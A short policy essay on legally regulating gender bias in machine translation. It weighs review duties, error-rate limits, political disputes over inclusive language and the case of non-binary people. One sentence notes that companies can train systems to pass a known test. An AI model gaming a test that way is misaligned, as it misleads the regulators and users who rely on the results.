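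A law can also give people a duty that doesn't improve anything. The American health rule requires a person to review the translation, but a tired reviewer may miss the masculine forms the system produced. A rule that specifies a technique would be worse, because the technique may fail or become obsolete. Limits on error rates are safer in this respect, but companies can train their systems to pass a known test.

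The most serious objection to a legal definition of unbiased translation is that it might settle a dispute about language that speakers have not settled. The definition would favour one side, and it might change after the next election. Every supplier would then have to change its defaults, whatever the people in the texts preferred. A government with the power to require neutral forms could also prohibit them, and several governments, including Bavaria's, already restrict some inclusive forms.

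This objection is much weaker when the source text states a person's gender, because hardly anyone in the dispute over inclusive language defends translating "she" as "he". A law could require suppliers to report such errors separately for women and men, retest after updates and correct published mistakes. It could let each buyer's style guide decide which form to use for people of unknown gender.

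The compromise would do least for non-binary people, whose preferred forms are the ones in dispute. A law could also require the use of the form a person has asked for, but only where other rules allow it. For example, a Bavarian state university could promise Alex Novak the phrase "hat eine Professur für Physik", because the state permits neutral wording, but it couldn't promise "Professor\*in".
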